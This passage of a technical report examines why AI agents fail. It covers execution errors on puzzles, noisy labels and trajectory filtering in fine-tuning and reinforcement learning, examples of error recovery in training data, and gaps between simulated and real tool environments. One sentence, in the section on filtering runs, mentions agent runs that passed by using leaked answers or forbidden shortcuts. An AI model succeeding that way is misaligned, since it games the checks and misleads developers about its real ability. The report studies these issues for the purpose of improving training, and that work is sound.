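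A later paper, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), gives the clearest evidence about execution. It supplied models with the best strategy for two of the Apple puzzles and prohibited tools. In one condition, the models made each move in a separate call that contained only the current position, so earlier mistakes did not appear in the context. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 percent on every move in puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places, most moves had error rates near zero, but a few had error rates above 50 percent. The difficult moves differed between models.

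This pattern contradicts the horizon formula's assumption of constant accuracy. Suppose a puzzle takes 195 moves, and a model has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each of 194 moves right but only a 10 percent chance on the remaining one. Its average accuracy per move is 99.4 percent, so the formula predicts a 33 percent chance of solving the puzzle, but the real chance is 8 percent.

Voting over repeated answers doesn't help when the model usually gets a move wrong. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20 percent of Checker Jumping puzzles at size 13, 100 percent at size 14, 0 percent at size 15 and 96 percent at size 16. A general limit on how much complexity the model can handle is unlikely to explain these results.

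Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, has the model look further ahead when its repeated answers disagree. The model predicts eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD takes a vote on the move where the predictions overlap. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle from size 13 to 16 and 80 percent at size 17. o4-mini's success rate at size 13 rose from 0 to 76 percent.

Execution error is therefore probably the main cause of the failures on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, though early stopping may have contributed. The evidence on River Crossing is weaker, because the failures that remain after removing the unsolvable puzzles could come from planning, execution or both. Execution errors still count as reasoning gaps under this report's definition, since the task and the information were sound. Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in the models they tested,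 but their results didn't show that the models were unable to plan.

### More realistic tasks

Puzzles leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the control that puzzles allow while using a realistic task, finding the component that caused a fault in a cloud computing system. They gave six open models a list of alerts, a map of how the system's parts depend on one another and, in most set-ups, simple tools for exploring the map. They ran 48,000 scenarios based on 300 recorded faults from two systems.

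The best model, Qwen3 32B, included the right component and type of fault among its three guesses in at most 36 percent of cases on the smaller system and 9 percent on the larger one, compared with 6 and 0.4 percent for random guessing. Models that received all the information at once and answered in a single pass often did as well as those that could investigate with tools, so poor use of tools can't be the whole problem.

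But the data were not entirely clean. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that their automatically generated alerts may contain noise. When they removed the alerts based on records of calls between services, accuracy often rose, by up to seven percentage points. The input therefore contributed to some of the apparent reasoning failures. Smaller models also struggled with the harness. When Qwen3 4B had to write a plan and then follow it, 87.3 percent of its runs ended in errors such as reaching the step limit.

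GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Correctness was at least 15 points lower in runs where the model fixed on one explanation too early, repeated work without progress, chose evidence arbitrarily or kept a belief after evidence had contradicted it. These are correlations, and a difficult fault could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Some other kinds of failure were associated with higher correctness. The models had to give three guesses, and often added poorly supported ones to a correct first guess.

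Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied task length with a benchmark called HORIZON. They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, regardless of how many an agent actually takes. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

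As tasks got longer, agents succeeded less often, and planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, made up a larger share of the failures. The HORIZON researchers conclude that larger base models alone won't be enough and that agents need better planning and memory. The evidence suggests this but doesn't establish it, because a language model assigned the causes by reading the runs. Its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 40, with a kappa of 0.84, but that agreement doesn't show that the labeled causes produced the failures. A stronger test would be to give the agent a correct plan, or remind it of the forgotten constraint, and see whether it then succeeded.

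The tasks also mixed reasoning problems with data problems. In one of the benchmark's examples of failure, a request for "churned users" didn't define the term, and the agent picked a definition that differed from the organisation's. It could not have worked out the right definition by planning better.

### What a failure on clean data establishes

If an agent fails repeatedly on a sound task with complete information, it has a reasoning gap under the conditions of the test. Switching on written reasoning or adding a lookahead routine can close the gap without changing the model, so a developer should try such changes before paying for retraining. Passing the test doesn't show that the agent is ready for deployment. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their own task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

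The test also doesn't show what caused the gap. Self-conditioning, for example, could result from training models to predict likely text, or from training data with too few examples of someone recovering from a mistake. The network's design may also matter. Qwen3-Next, which uses a different mechanism for handling long texts, lasted longer on the summing task than some larger models of the usual design, but its training may differ from theirs too. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models that further training might change, not as inherent properties of transformers. To find out whether the data is responsible, researchers have to train the same network on different data and repeat the test.

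## Testing whether noisy training data is the cause

A model that reasons badly on clean tasks may have learned to do so from bad examples. For agents, much of the relevant training happens after pretraining and takes two forms.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect trajectories, usually from a stronger model, and train the agent's model to make each recorded action more probable. The model therefore learns to copy any mistakes in the trajectories too. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems itself. A program called a verifier scores each attempt by comparing it with a stored answer, the *label*, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

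### How errors get into a model

GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose label is wrong, and four of them match the label. Those four get an advantage of 1.73. The other 12, including any correct ones, get −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the mistake. If no attempt matches the label, all 16 score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label *active* if the model can produce it and *inactive* if it can't.

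The reward can also be wrong even when the label is correct. A verifier that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different numbers penalises correct reasoning, much as an overly strict benchmark grader does.

Flawed fine-tuning data can also cause failures that look like poor reasoning. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained on unfiltered runs imitates wrong actions and treats glitches in the environment as normal. If the people who demonstrated refunds always opened the first search result, the refund agent would learn to do the same. When it then picked the wrong one of two customers named Maria Lopez, the mistake would look like carelessness. Gaps in the demonstrations can cause failures too. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on 16 different selections of runs, and none of the models wrote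 properly formatted tool calls. Han attributes this to the training data, in which such calls made up at most 3 percent of the agent's turns.

Wrong labels can cause symptoms that look like a weakness in the network. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a maths model on labels taken from its own wrong answers. It received 149 percent more reward than the same model trained on correct labels, because it already favoured those answers. It also explored fewer alternatives, and its responses to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, averaged 932 tokens instead of 1,343. Someone who tested only the finished model would see short, overconfident reasoning but couldn't tell that wrong labels had caused it.

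### Changing only the data

To test whether the data is responsible, researchers train two copies of the same model, one on the original data and one on a corrected version, using the same training algorithm and amount of computation. They then compare the results on an evaluation whose answers someone has checked.

Zhu and Kang tested this with BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. One researcher reviewed 600 training questions and proposed corrections, and another verified them. They found errors in 372, or 62 percent. Zhu and Kang then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original set and, separately, on the corrected set. The models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate. Both sets had the same questions, so the wrong labels are the likely cause.

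The evaluation needed correcting too, and an outside company had fixed 161 of its 498 questions. On the uncorrected version, a model that had learned the original annotators' habits might have scored better by repeating their mistakes.

A comparison like this is easy to get wrong, because changing the data often changes other things as well.

| What else may change | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
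| Dataset size | Deleting bad examples also leaves fewer examples | Correct the examples, or delete equally many at random from the comparison set |
| Difficulty | Filters tend to delete the hardest tasks | Use the same tasks in both sets |
| Format | Scores rise because the model learns how to present its answers | Train another model that earns rewards for format alone |
| Contamination | The model has already seen the test, or the "wrong" labels include correct ones | Use tests newer than the model, and recheck the labels |
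| Training length | A larger set gives the model more updates | Fix the number of updates |

Correcting faulty training data can help more than deleting it. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a robot trained on a set of demonstrations that included some with the wrong instruction succeeded 73.8 percent of the time. Deleting the suspect demonstrations raised this to 78.8 percent, while correcting their instructions instead raised it to 90.0 percent. After the deletion, the robot succeeded at only 40 percent of its placement tasks, probably because it had fewer examples of placing things.

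Filtering out failed runs can remove many of the hardest tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), GPT-5 attempted 555 machine-learning tasks up to 256 times each and never beat the supplied baseline on 195 of them. Keeping only runs that beat the baseline therefore removes more than a third of the tasks.

If correcting the data closes the gap, the architecture was not the cause. If it doesn't, the experiment rules out only the corrected errors. The data may still lack some kind of example, or come from a simulation that differs from the real setting. The fault may also date from pretraining. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* that a short first stage of training on synthetic sequences reduced the harm from noisy text in pretraining.

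### The dispute over noisy rewards

In 2025, several papers reported that RLVR hardly needs correct labels. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues trained a model on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, was within 5 percent of what the same model reached with clean data. Shao's group suggested that training was bringing out reasoning patterns the model had learned in pretraining. Lv and colleagues reported large gains even with 40 percent of the rewards flipped at random. If these results held generally, a team could stop worrying about labels and work on its algorithm.

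Zhu and Kang replied in March 2026 that they had checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match two versions of the same answer written in different formats.

They then rechecked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer it could find for each problem, a program looked for labels that matched one, and GPT-5 judged whether each remaining label was equivalent to a correct answer. People inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgements at a time and revised its instructions until they found no errors in a fresh 100. Removing the problems whose labels were judged correct cut the set by 16.4 percent, to 12,769 problems. The check may still have missed some correct labels, because if only 16.4 percent were correct,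 a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1 percent of the time. Any correct labels that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

Compared with training on correct labels, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong labels lowered accuracy by 9.0 percent on MATH-500, 10.0 percent on AIME and 8.5 percent on AMC, another competition. Training on random numbers as labels was far worse, lowering accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 percent below its level before training.

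A model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, whatever the answer was, did as well as the model trained on wrong labels, or better. The earlier papers were right that a model can improve on a benchmark while training on wrong labels, but this result suggests that the improvement comes from formatting. When the models could make several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

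Zhu and Kang object to the kind of noise in Lv and colleagues' work. If a verifier flips each reward independently with probability q, a correct attempt gets an average reward of 1 − q and a wrong one gets q. With q = 0.4, these are 0.6 and 0.4, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. With a wrong label, the error is the same every time, so correct attempts always get 0 and attempts that match the wrong label always get 1. Most real verifiers are fixed programs, so wrong labels are the more realistic case.

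They also tried five newer algorithms on a training set with half its labels wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 percent below plain GRPO trained on clean data, and none beat plain GRPO trained on the noisy data by more than 2 percent on every benchmark. One of them, PGFC, corrects rewards for a known error rate, but it did not help consistently even when given the true rate. It assumes errors occur at random, whereas wrong labels cluster on particular problems.

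"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results. With 10 percent of labels wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percent. The maths experiments also used a single 7-billion-parameter model, but the BIRD experiment found losses of about the same size using much larger models and real mistakes by human annotators.

In April, Yang and colleagues published the closest thing to a reply, although they don't present it as one. Their algorithm, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each problem. If that answer stays the same and its share of the attempts keeps growing, the algorithm replaces the stored label with it. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 maths problems and replaced half the labels with "inactive" ones, strings the model would almost never write. Under GRPO, the model averaged 36.1 percent on six benchmarks. With label refinement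 it averaged 44.9 percent, slightly above the 44.5 percent that GRPO reached when only a tenth of the labels were bad. Across all noise levels, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones.

So an algorithm can recover much of the loss in some conditions. This one repairs the labels, and it relies on the model giving the right answer more often than the particular wrong answer in the label. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels are the kind of mistake their model already tended to make, so on many of those problems its most common answer may be the wrong one, and the algorithm would leave the bad label in place. Running the algorithm on their data would show how serious this limit is.

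### Filtering against quantity

For agents, the usual question is which runs to keep in the training data. In a study published in July 2026, Han started with 67,074 coding-agent runs and scored each successful one for quality. Runs scored higher if they had few retries after errors, few steps, varied actions and good use of what the agent had read. Han then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs, chosen at random or by score. Models of this size solve only about 1 percent of SWE-bench Verified, too few problems to compare the fine-tuned models, so Han measured *loss*, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions in unseen runs.

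Doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 runs cut loss by about 12.7 percent. Choosing the best-scoring runs instead of random ones changed loss by less than 1 percent at either size and by 3.6 percent at 2,000 runs. Han cautiously takes this as a sign that filtering becomes more useful as the dataset grows.

That 3.6 percent, however, comes from test runs that Han picked with the same quality score. The advantage disappears on other runs.

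| Test runs | Loss, 2,000 random runs | Loss, 2,000 best-scoring runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by quality score | 0.3871 | 0.3732 |
| Random | 0.3939 | 0.3943 |
| Bottom tenth by quality score | 0.4190 | 0.4269 |

The filtered model got better at predicting the style of run that the filter tends to keep and worse at predicting the opposite style. We don't know whether it would also solve more tasks. Every model trained on its data twice, so doubling the data also doubled the number of updates, and some of the 12.7 percent gain from more data may come from longer training.

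Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCurate*, did measure task success. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on 1,000 runs selected in different ways from two pools, one of 4,286 runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and one of 17,220 runs that Nvidia released. Their own filter combines fixed rules with a scoring guide. A language model kept rewriting both until the filter's rankings agreed with another model's judgments of which runs would make better training examples. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

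| Training data | DeepSeek pool | Nvidia pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 random runs | 61.7 | 52.9 |
| 1,000 successful runs | 61.9 | 54.4 |
| 1,000 runs, hand-written rules | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| 1,000 runs, MetaCurate | 64.0 | 56.5 |
| All runs | 63.1 | 54.0 |

Good filtering helped more than extra data here. Training on the 1,000 runs that MetaCurate selected worked at least as well as training on all of either pool. Differences of about a point mean little, because Kim and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times but don't report repeating the training. The source of the runs seems to have mattered more than filtering or quantity, since training on 1,000 randomly chosen DeepSeek runs gave a score more than seven points higher than training on all 17,220 Nvidia runs. But the training settings may have differed between the pools.

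Both studies found little benefit from keeping only successful runs. Doing so made almost no difference in Han's experiments or in the DeepSeek pool, and raised the score by 1.5 points in the Nvidia pool. Success is only a rough guide to a run's value as training data. When Kim and colleagues' judge compared one successful run with one failed run, it rated the failed run the better training example 28.3 percent of the time. A run may also have succeeded through cheating. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) rejects runs that depend on leaked answers or forbidden shortcuts, even if they pass.

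*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects for an agent whose task is to train other models. The agent scored 5.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning. Keeping only runs that improved the trained model raised this to 26.1, removing runs with known bad habits alone raised it to 30.7, and applying both filters raised it to 53.3. Both filters together left 1,240 trajectories, but the paper doesn't give the sizes of the two single-filter sets, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to data quality. Few runs on hard maths tasks passed the outcome filter, because they rarely improved the trained model, and the final agent scored zero on AIME. Someone diagnosing that agent could easily mistake this gap in the training data for a limit on its mathematical ability.

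Cai and colleagues likewise got their best results by keeping only runs that beat the baseline. They also found that a 4-billion-parameter model learned more from a smaller set of complete runs than from a larger set in which they had cut long runs short.

*CurateEvo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised a small model's score on ACEBench, a test of tool use, from 32.1 to 56.7 while keeping the base model and training recipe fixed. Removing noisy data may not explain the whole gain, because the method also writes new training examples and gives the agent a memory to consult while it works. When Kim and colleagues adapted the method for fine-tuning alone, it beat random selection by about one point. Wang and colleagues also found that heavy pruning lowered scores, and they suggest that it removed useful long runs and rare failures.

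### Losing the examples of recovery

If a developer deletes every run in which the refund agent opened the wrong customer's record, none of the remaining runs will show an agent noticing that the email addresses don't match and going back. The trained agent will still occasionally open a wrong record, and will then face a situation its training never covered. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that keeping only successful runs can remove the material that teaches diagnosis and recovery.

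How many error recoveries a filter removes depends on its rule. A filter that keeps only successful runs will keep those in which the agent made a mistake, fixed it and finished the task, but it drops a good recovery if the run later failed for another reason. A filter on errors or retries can remove recoveries even from successful runs. The most influential part of Han's quality score was a penalty for retrying after an error.

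In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly on agents that operate desktop software. They collected failed runs, found the step where each went wrong, and restored the computer to a point at or after that step. A model then continued with hints about the error until a checker confirmed that it had completed the task. They removed the hints from the training examples, so the trained agent had to learn to notice the problem unprompted. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary successful runs and another copy on the same amount of text from these recoveries.

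| Training data | Noticed an earlier error | Solved a new task in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Recovery runs helped more on both measures, including on tasks that the agent started from scratch. This makes sense if agents often make their own mistakes during a task. Part of the gain on new tasks may come from familiarity, because Hu and colleagues built their training tasks from tasks in the same benchmark, MyPCBench. But the model trained on recovery runs also improved from 24.1 to 34.9 percent on a different benchmark, Odysseys.

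An agent that does well on ordinary tasks may still be bad at recovering from errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 percent of MyPCBench tasks from scratch, but when it took over its own failed runs, it noticed at most 18.5 percent of the errors. Such errors are hard to catch; in the failures Hu and colleagues annotated, errors became visible a median of 17 steps after the agent made them.

Keeping mistakes in the data risks teaching the agent to make them. One solution is to let the model read a mistake without training it to produce one. *ReTerm* (2026) puts the failed attempt in the model's input and trains it only on the text a stronger model wrote while recovering. For the refund agent, that would mean leaving the wrong search at step 4 in the history and training only on the later steps, where the agent spots the mismatch and opens the right record. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) applies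 the same idea to single steps, dropping wrong actions as training targets in both successful and failed runs, so the good steps in failed runs can still be used. *VeriGraph* (2026) takes a simpler approach and keeps a small share of runs whose mistakes the agent later corrected.

*CLEANER* (2026) argues for the opposite policy. When the agent's code crashes during reinforcement learning, the model writes a corrected version, which replaces the failed code in the training data as if the agent had got it right the first time. This is meant to reward sound reasoning instead of repeated trial and error. It may suit crashes, which produce an error message and could be avoided by a better first attempt. It is riskier for mistakes like opening the wrong Maria's record, where no error message appears and the agent has to notice the problem itself.

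## Testing whether sandboxed data is the cause

Training data can be free of errors and still teach an agent bad habits. Suppose a developer trains the refund agent in a simulated shop where every customer has a different name, every request includes an order number and the refund tool always works. Every example is correct, so an audit of the labels would find nothing wrong. But the agent never learns what to do when the refund tool times out, or when a customer just writes "I want my money back".

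To test whether a sandbox like this caused a failure, researchers can use the same kind of comparison they use for wrong labels. They train one copy of the model on the sandbox as it is, and another on real records or on a version of the sandbox that includes the missing conditions. They then test both copies under those conditions.

### Why developers use simulations

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of tool calls. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 15,096 invented tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If each attempt makes ten calls, one pass through the tasks takes about 2.4 million calls. Real services would charge for many of them, and practice refunds would move real money. Some services would also fail or change partway through training. If the same call returns different results in two attempts, training may favour one attempt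 only because it was lucky.

Programming a realistic simulation takes a lot of work too, so some researchers have a language model simulate the tools' responses. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) give the model the tool descriptions, the history of the run and an example trajectory, and it writes a plausible response to each call.

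Simulations usually leave out the faults found in real software. *AgentRobustBench* collected bug reports from public software projects to identify them. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool. Two servers registered tools under the same name, which froze OpenAI's agent software. An update to one tool's definition crashed a program that runs models. Customers also phrase the same request in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which an agent should treat alike.

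### Four places where simulation and deployment differ

Roboticists call the loss of performance outside a simulator the *sim-to-real gap*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to language-model agents and define the gap as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where π is the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, and ψₛ and ψᵣ are its scores on the same measure in the simulation and in the real environment. If the refund agent completes 90 percent of simulated requests and 60 percent of real ones, the gap is 30 percentage points.

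They trace the gap to four elements of a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step.

| Element | What it means for an agent with tools | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The requests, tool descriptions and results it reads | Training requests were in English, but a customer writes in Chinese |
| Actions | The tools it can call | Deployment has two refund tools with the same name and different parameters |
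| Rewards | What counts as a good outcome | Training scored only correctness, but the business also pays for each call |
| Transitions | What happens after a call | The refund tool always worked in training, but now it sometimes times out |

Differences in what an agent observes can raise its error rate. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5 percent for English requests to 28.5 percent for Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 percent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English. The comparison shows that the language of the request caused failures, but not that English-heavy training did, because nobody retrained the models.

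### How much each kind of difference matters

AgentRobustBench takes 199 tasks from five existing tool-use benchmarks and disturbs them in 22 ways, each belonging to one of the four elements. The researchers tested 21 models, nearly all open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Typos and rewordings lowered every model's performance by less than five percentage points. Duplicate or redundant tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading tool metadata, such as a name that suggests a cheap tool when the description lists a higher price, lowered it by about 40 points on average. The benchmark classifies these metadata cases as reward differences because they concern cost and speed, although the agent sees them only as text.

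Run-time errors lower scores by about 30 points. The harness tests for this by replacing the result of the agent's first tool call with an error message and scoring what the agent does next. In one case, a user asked for their bank balance and supplied the access token the tool needed. The model called the right tool, received a timeout, and asked the user for the token again, when it only had to repeat the call.

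Bigger models were not reliably better at recovering from errors. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion version on undisturbed tasks, but after a run-time error it was right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for the smaller model. Among the Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter version recovered more often than the 8-billion and 32-billion versions.

The benchmark's scoring may account for part of these drops. In one metadata test, the user asked for the capital of Brazil and the model called `country_info.capital`, the correct tool in the original task. It scored zero because the disturbed version had added a tool called `cou_info.cap` and made that the only right answer. The researchers call this name bias, since only the description identified the expected tool. But the user had asked only for the capital, and the original tool was still on the list.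 The run-time tests have a similar problem because they give credit only for a correct retry, even when the error message reports invalid or expired credentials and an agent might do better to tell the user.

### Training on disturbed examples

Roboticists often narrow the sim-to-real gap with *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's friction, lighting and other properties during training so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the robot has practised on. The AgentRobustBench researchers applied this method to tool use. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ToolRL, a published training recipe based on GRPO. They kept the code and settings but replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. The disturbances altered requests, tool lists and metadata but included no run-time errors.

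The table gives the percentage of tasks each version got right. The last column is the difference between the clean and run-time-error scores.

| Training of the 3B model | Clean tasks | Misleading metadata | Run-time errors | Run-time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, half disturbed | 65.8 | 29.5 | 42.6 | 23.2 |
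| Reinforcement learning, all disturbed | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 23.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, clean examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 57.7 |

Training on disturbed examples reduced the run-time gap by about 27 percent, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. Since the model, algorithm and settings stayed the same, the data must have made the difference. Accuracy on clean tasks barely changed, so the model had not just become better at using tools in general. It also could not have memorised how to respond to a timeout, because the training data contained none.

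The researchers think the model trained on disturbed examples learned to be more persistent. Out of 1,194 run-time tests, the model trained on clean examples failed 808, and in 380 of those it gave up without making another call. The model trained on disturbed examples failed 702 and gave up in about 240 of those. It also made slightly more wrong calls, as expected from a model that tries more often.

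The first row of the table complicates the 27 percent figure because the gap was already 23.7 points before any tool training, almost the same as after training on disturbed examples. Clean training seems to have widened the gap, while disturbed training mostly avoided doing so. The confidence intervals are wide, so we can't be sure how much clean training widened it. If the pattern is real, it strengthens the case against the clean data, but it also means the disturbed data did little to fix the model's original weakness.

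The training method matters as well. The supervised model scored 2.1 percent, and reinforcement learning on clean examples did much better. A model that copies trajectories in which every tool works the first time has no example of a second attempt. A team with the supervised model could reasonably try changing either the method or the data.

### The other 73 percent

The experiment doesn't explain the remaining 23 points. The training examples still contained no run-time errors, so missing data may account for many of them. The small model and a reward that didn't specifically favour retrying may also have contributed, and the scoring rule may have marked some sensible answers as failures.

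Another result suggests that adding the missing condition to the training data would help. Training on disturbed requests and tool lists alone raised accuracy on misleading metadata from 18.8 to 23.0 percent, while an equally large training set that also included misleading metadata raised it to 30.3 percent. Training on run-time errors might bring a similar gain. However, persistence does not always lead to recovery. When the same timeout recurred on up to three calls, the clean-trained model's recovery rate fell from 47.7 to 14.6 percent.

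Developers also have to decide how many errors to add. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested the effect of random tool failures while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Low failure rates made little difference, but at 10 percent the model clearly did worse. *Bench2Robust* (2026) disturbs 40 percent of tool calls in both training and testing. That rate is deliberately severe and isn't meant to estimate how often real services fail. A team with a deployed agent can count the errors in its logs and set the simulator to match.

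The types of error matter too. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) points out that a model's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed set of errors gradually stops resembling them. Its method generates errors during training instead.

It isn't clear whether the AgentRobustBench training result extends to larger models or longer conversations. The researchers trained one small model on about 4,000 examples and tested it on single-turn tasks. In a longer conversation, an agent might recover by asking the user a question, or one bad response might lead to several more. The only closed commercial model in the comparison was o4-mini, from 2025. The experiment is good evidence that clean data can make a small model brittle, but a team that suspects the same of a large model would have to repeat the experiment on that model.

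Replacing simulated tools with real ones may not solve the problem. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) first found several weaknesses in agents trained with a simulated distance calculator. The study then switched to a real driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap, retrained the models on its responses and disturbed the tool in the same ways. The same weaknesses appeared. For example, models trained by supervised fine-tuning almost never declined to continue after a fatal error. So the simulated tool alone doesn't explain the findings, and training on orderly records from a real service can leave an agent just as unprepared.

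### Evidence that simulated training works

Several groups have improved agents considerably with synthetic data. Lyu and colleagues took descriptions of people from Persona Hub, an existing collection, and had a large model write a task for each person, along with the steps and tools needed to complete it. A smaller model then simulated both the tools and the user. It kept a record of earlier calls in each task so that repeated calls would get the same answer.

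Their most useful step for diagnosis was to withhold information from the agent. In one task, the agent was told only that a checkout service was returning errors again. The simulated user knew that a new version had just gone live, but mentioned it only if asked. The table shows the effect of this on Qwen3-8B in the three parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and in the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

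| Training data | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Maths and search tasks only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Synthetic tool tasks added, full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Synthetic tool tasks added, details withheld | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

The synthetic tool tasks added almost nothing when the instructions were complete, but the same kind of simulation produced large gains when the agent had to ask for missing details. The sandbox's contents evidently mattered more than whether it was real.

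Training with a simulation can even work better than training with the environment it imitates. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on office tasks, once with the benchmark's own software and once with o4-mini simulating it. After simulated training, the model solved 64.7 percent of tasks involving two applications and 34.5 percent of those involving three, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 percent after training with the actual software. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had about 50 tasks, so the differences may amount to only two or three tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to better error messages. The original software returned a short, fixed failure notice, while the simulator described the specific problem, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break.

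In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into exercises with tools. In one exercise, the agent has to find the number in a list closest to a target by calling a tool that reveals one entry at a time, rather than by writing code. Reinforcement learning on these exercises raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on τ-bench by 8.7 points, even though the exercises look nothing like the benchmark's customer-service tasks.

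Du and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions raised the model's score on new exercises of the same kind from 30.1 to 65.6 percent. Its average on other benchmarks fell slightly, from 42.3 to 41.3, whereas reinforcement learning raised that average to 49.6. Testing the supervised model only in the sandbox would not have revealed the decline on other benchmarks.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* that a simulator doesn't have to match reality closely, as long as its responses are reasonable and consistent. An agent learning to use a weather service needs to pass the right city and date and read the answer correctly, and it can learn that from invented weather. They had Qwen3-8B simulate the tasks, users, tools and grader for another copy of itself, and the trained copy improved on all six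 sets of tasks they tested. The argument is convincing for learning how to call a tool, but less so for learning when to distrust one, because that depends on how real tools fail.

Tang and colleagues also reran Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning method on Qwen3-8B. The model's score rose from 24 to 38 percent on τ²-bench's airline tasks but fell from 87.8 to 32.4 percent on one set of simple BFCL tool calls. Tang and colleagues have a competing method, and the settings they used may have suited Li and colleagues' method badly. Even so, the drop is a good reason to test a sandbox-trained agent on tasks from outside the sandbox.

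Most of this evidence is also limited because it shows only that training in one simulation helps in another, since a language model plays the customer in τ²-bench. Lyu and colleagues came closer to real conditions by having agents answer three sets of research questions using live Google searches. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 59.7, 45.0 and 48.5 on the three sets, while a model of the same size trained on 30,000 existing maths and search examples scored 58.5, 33.0 and 44.5.

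### Simulated customers and real ones

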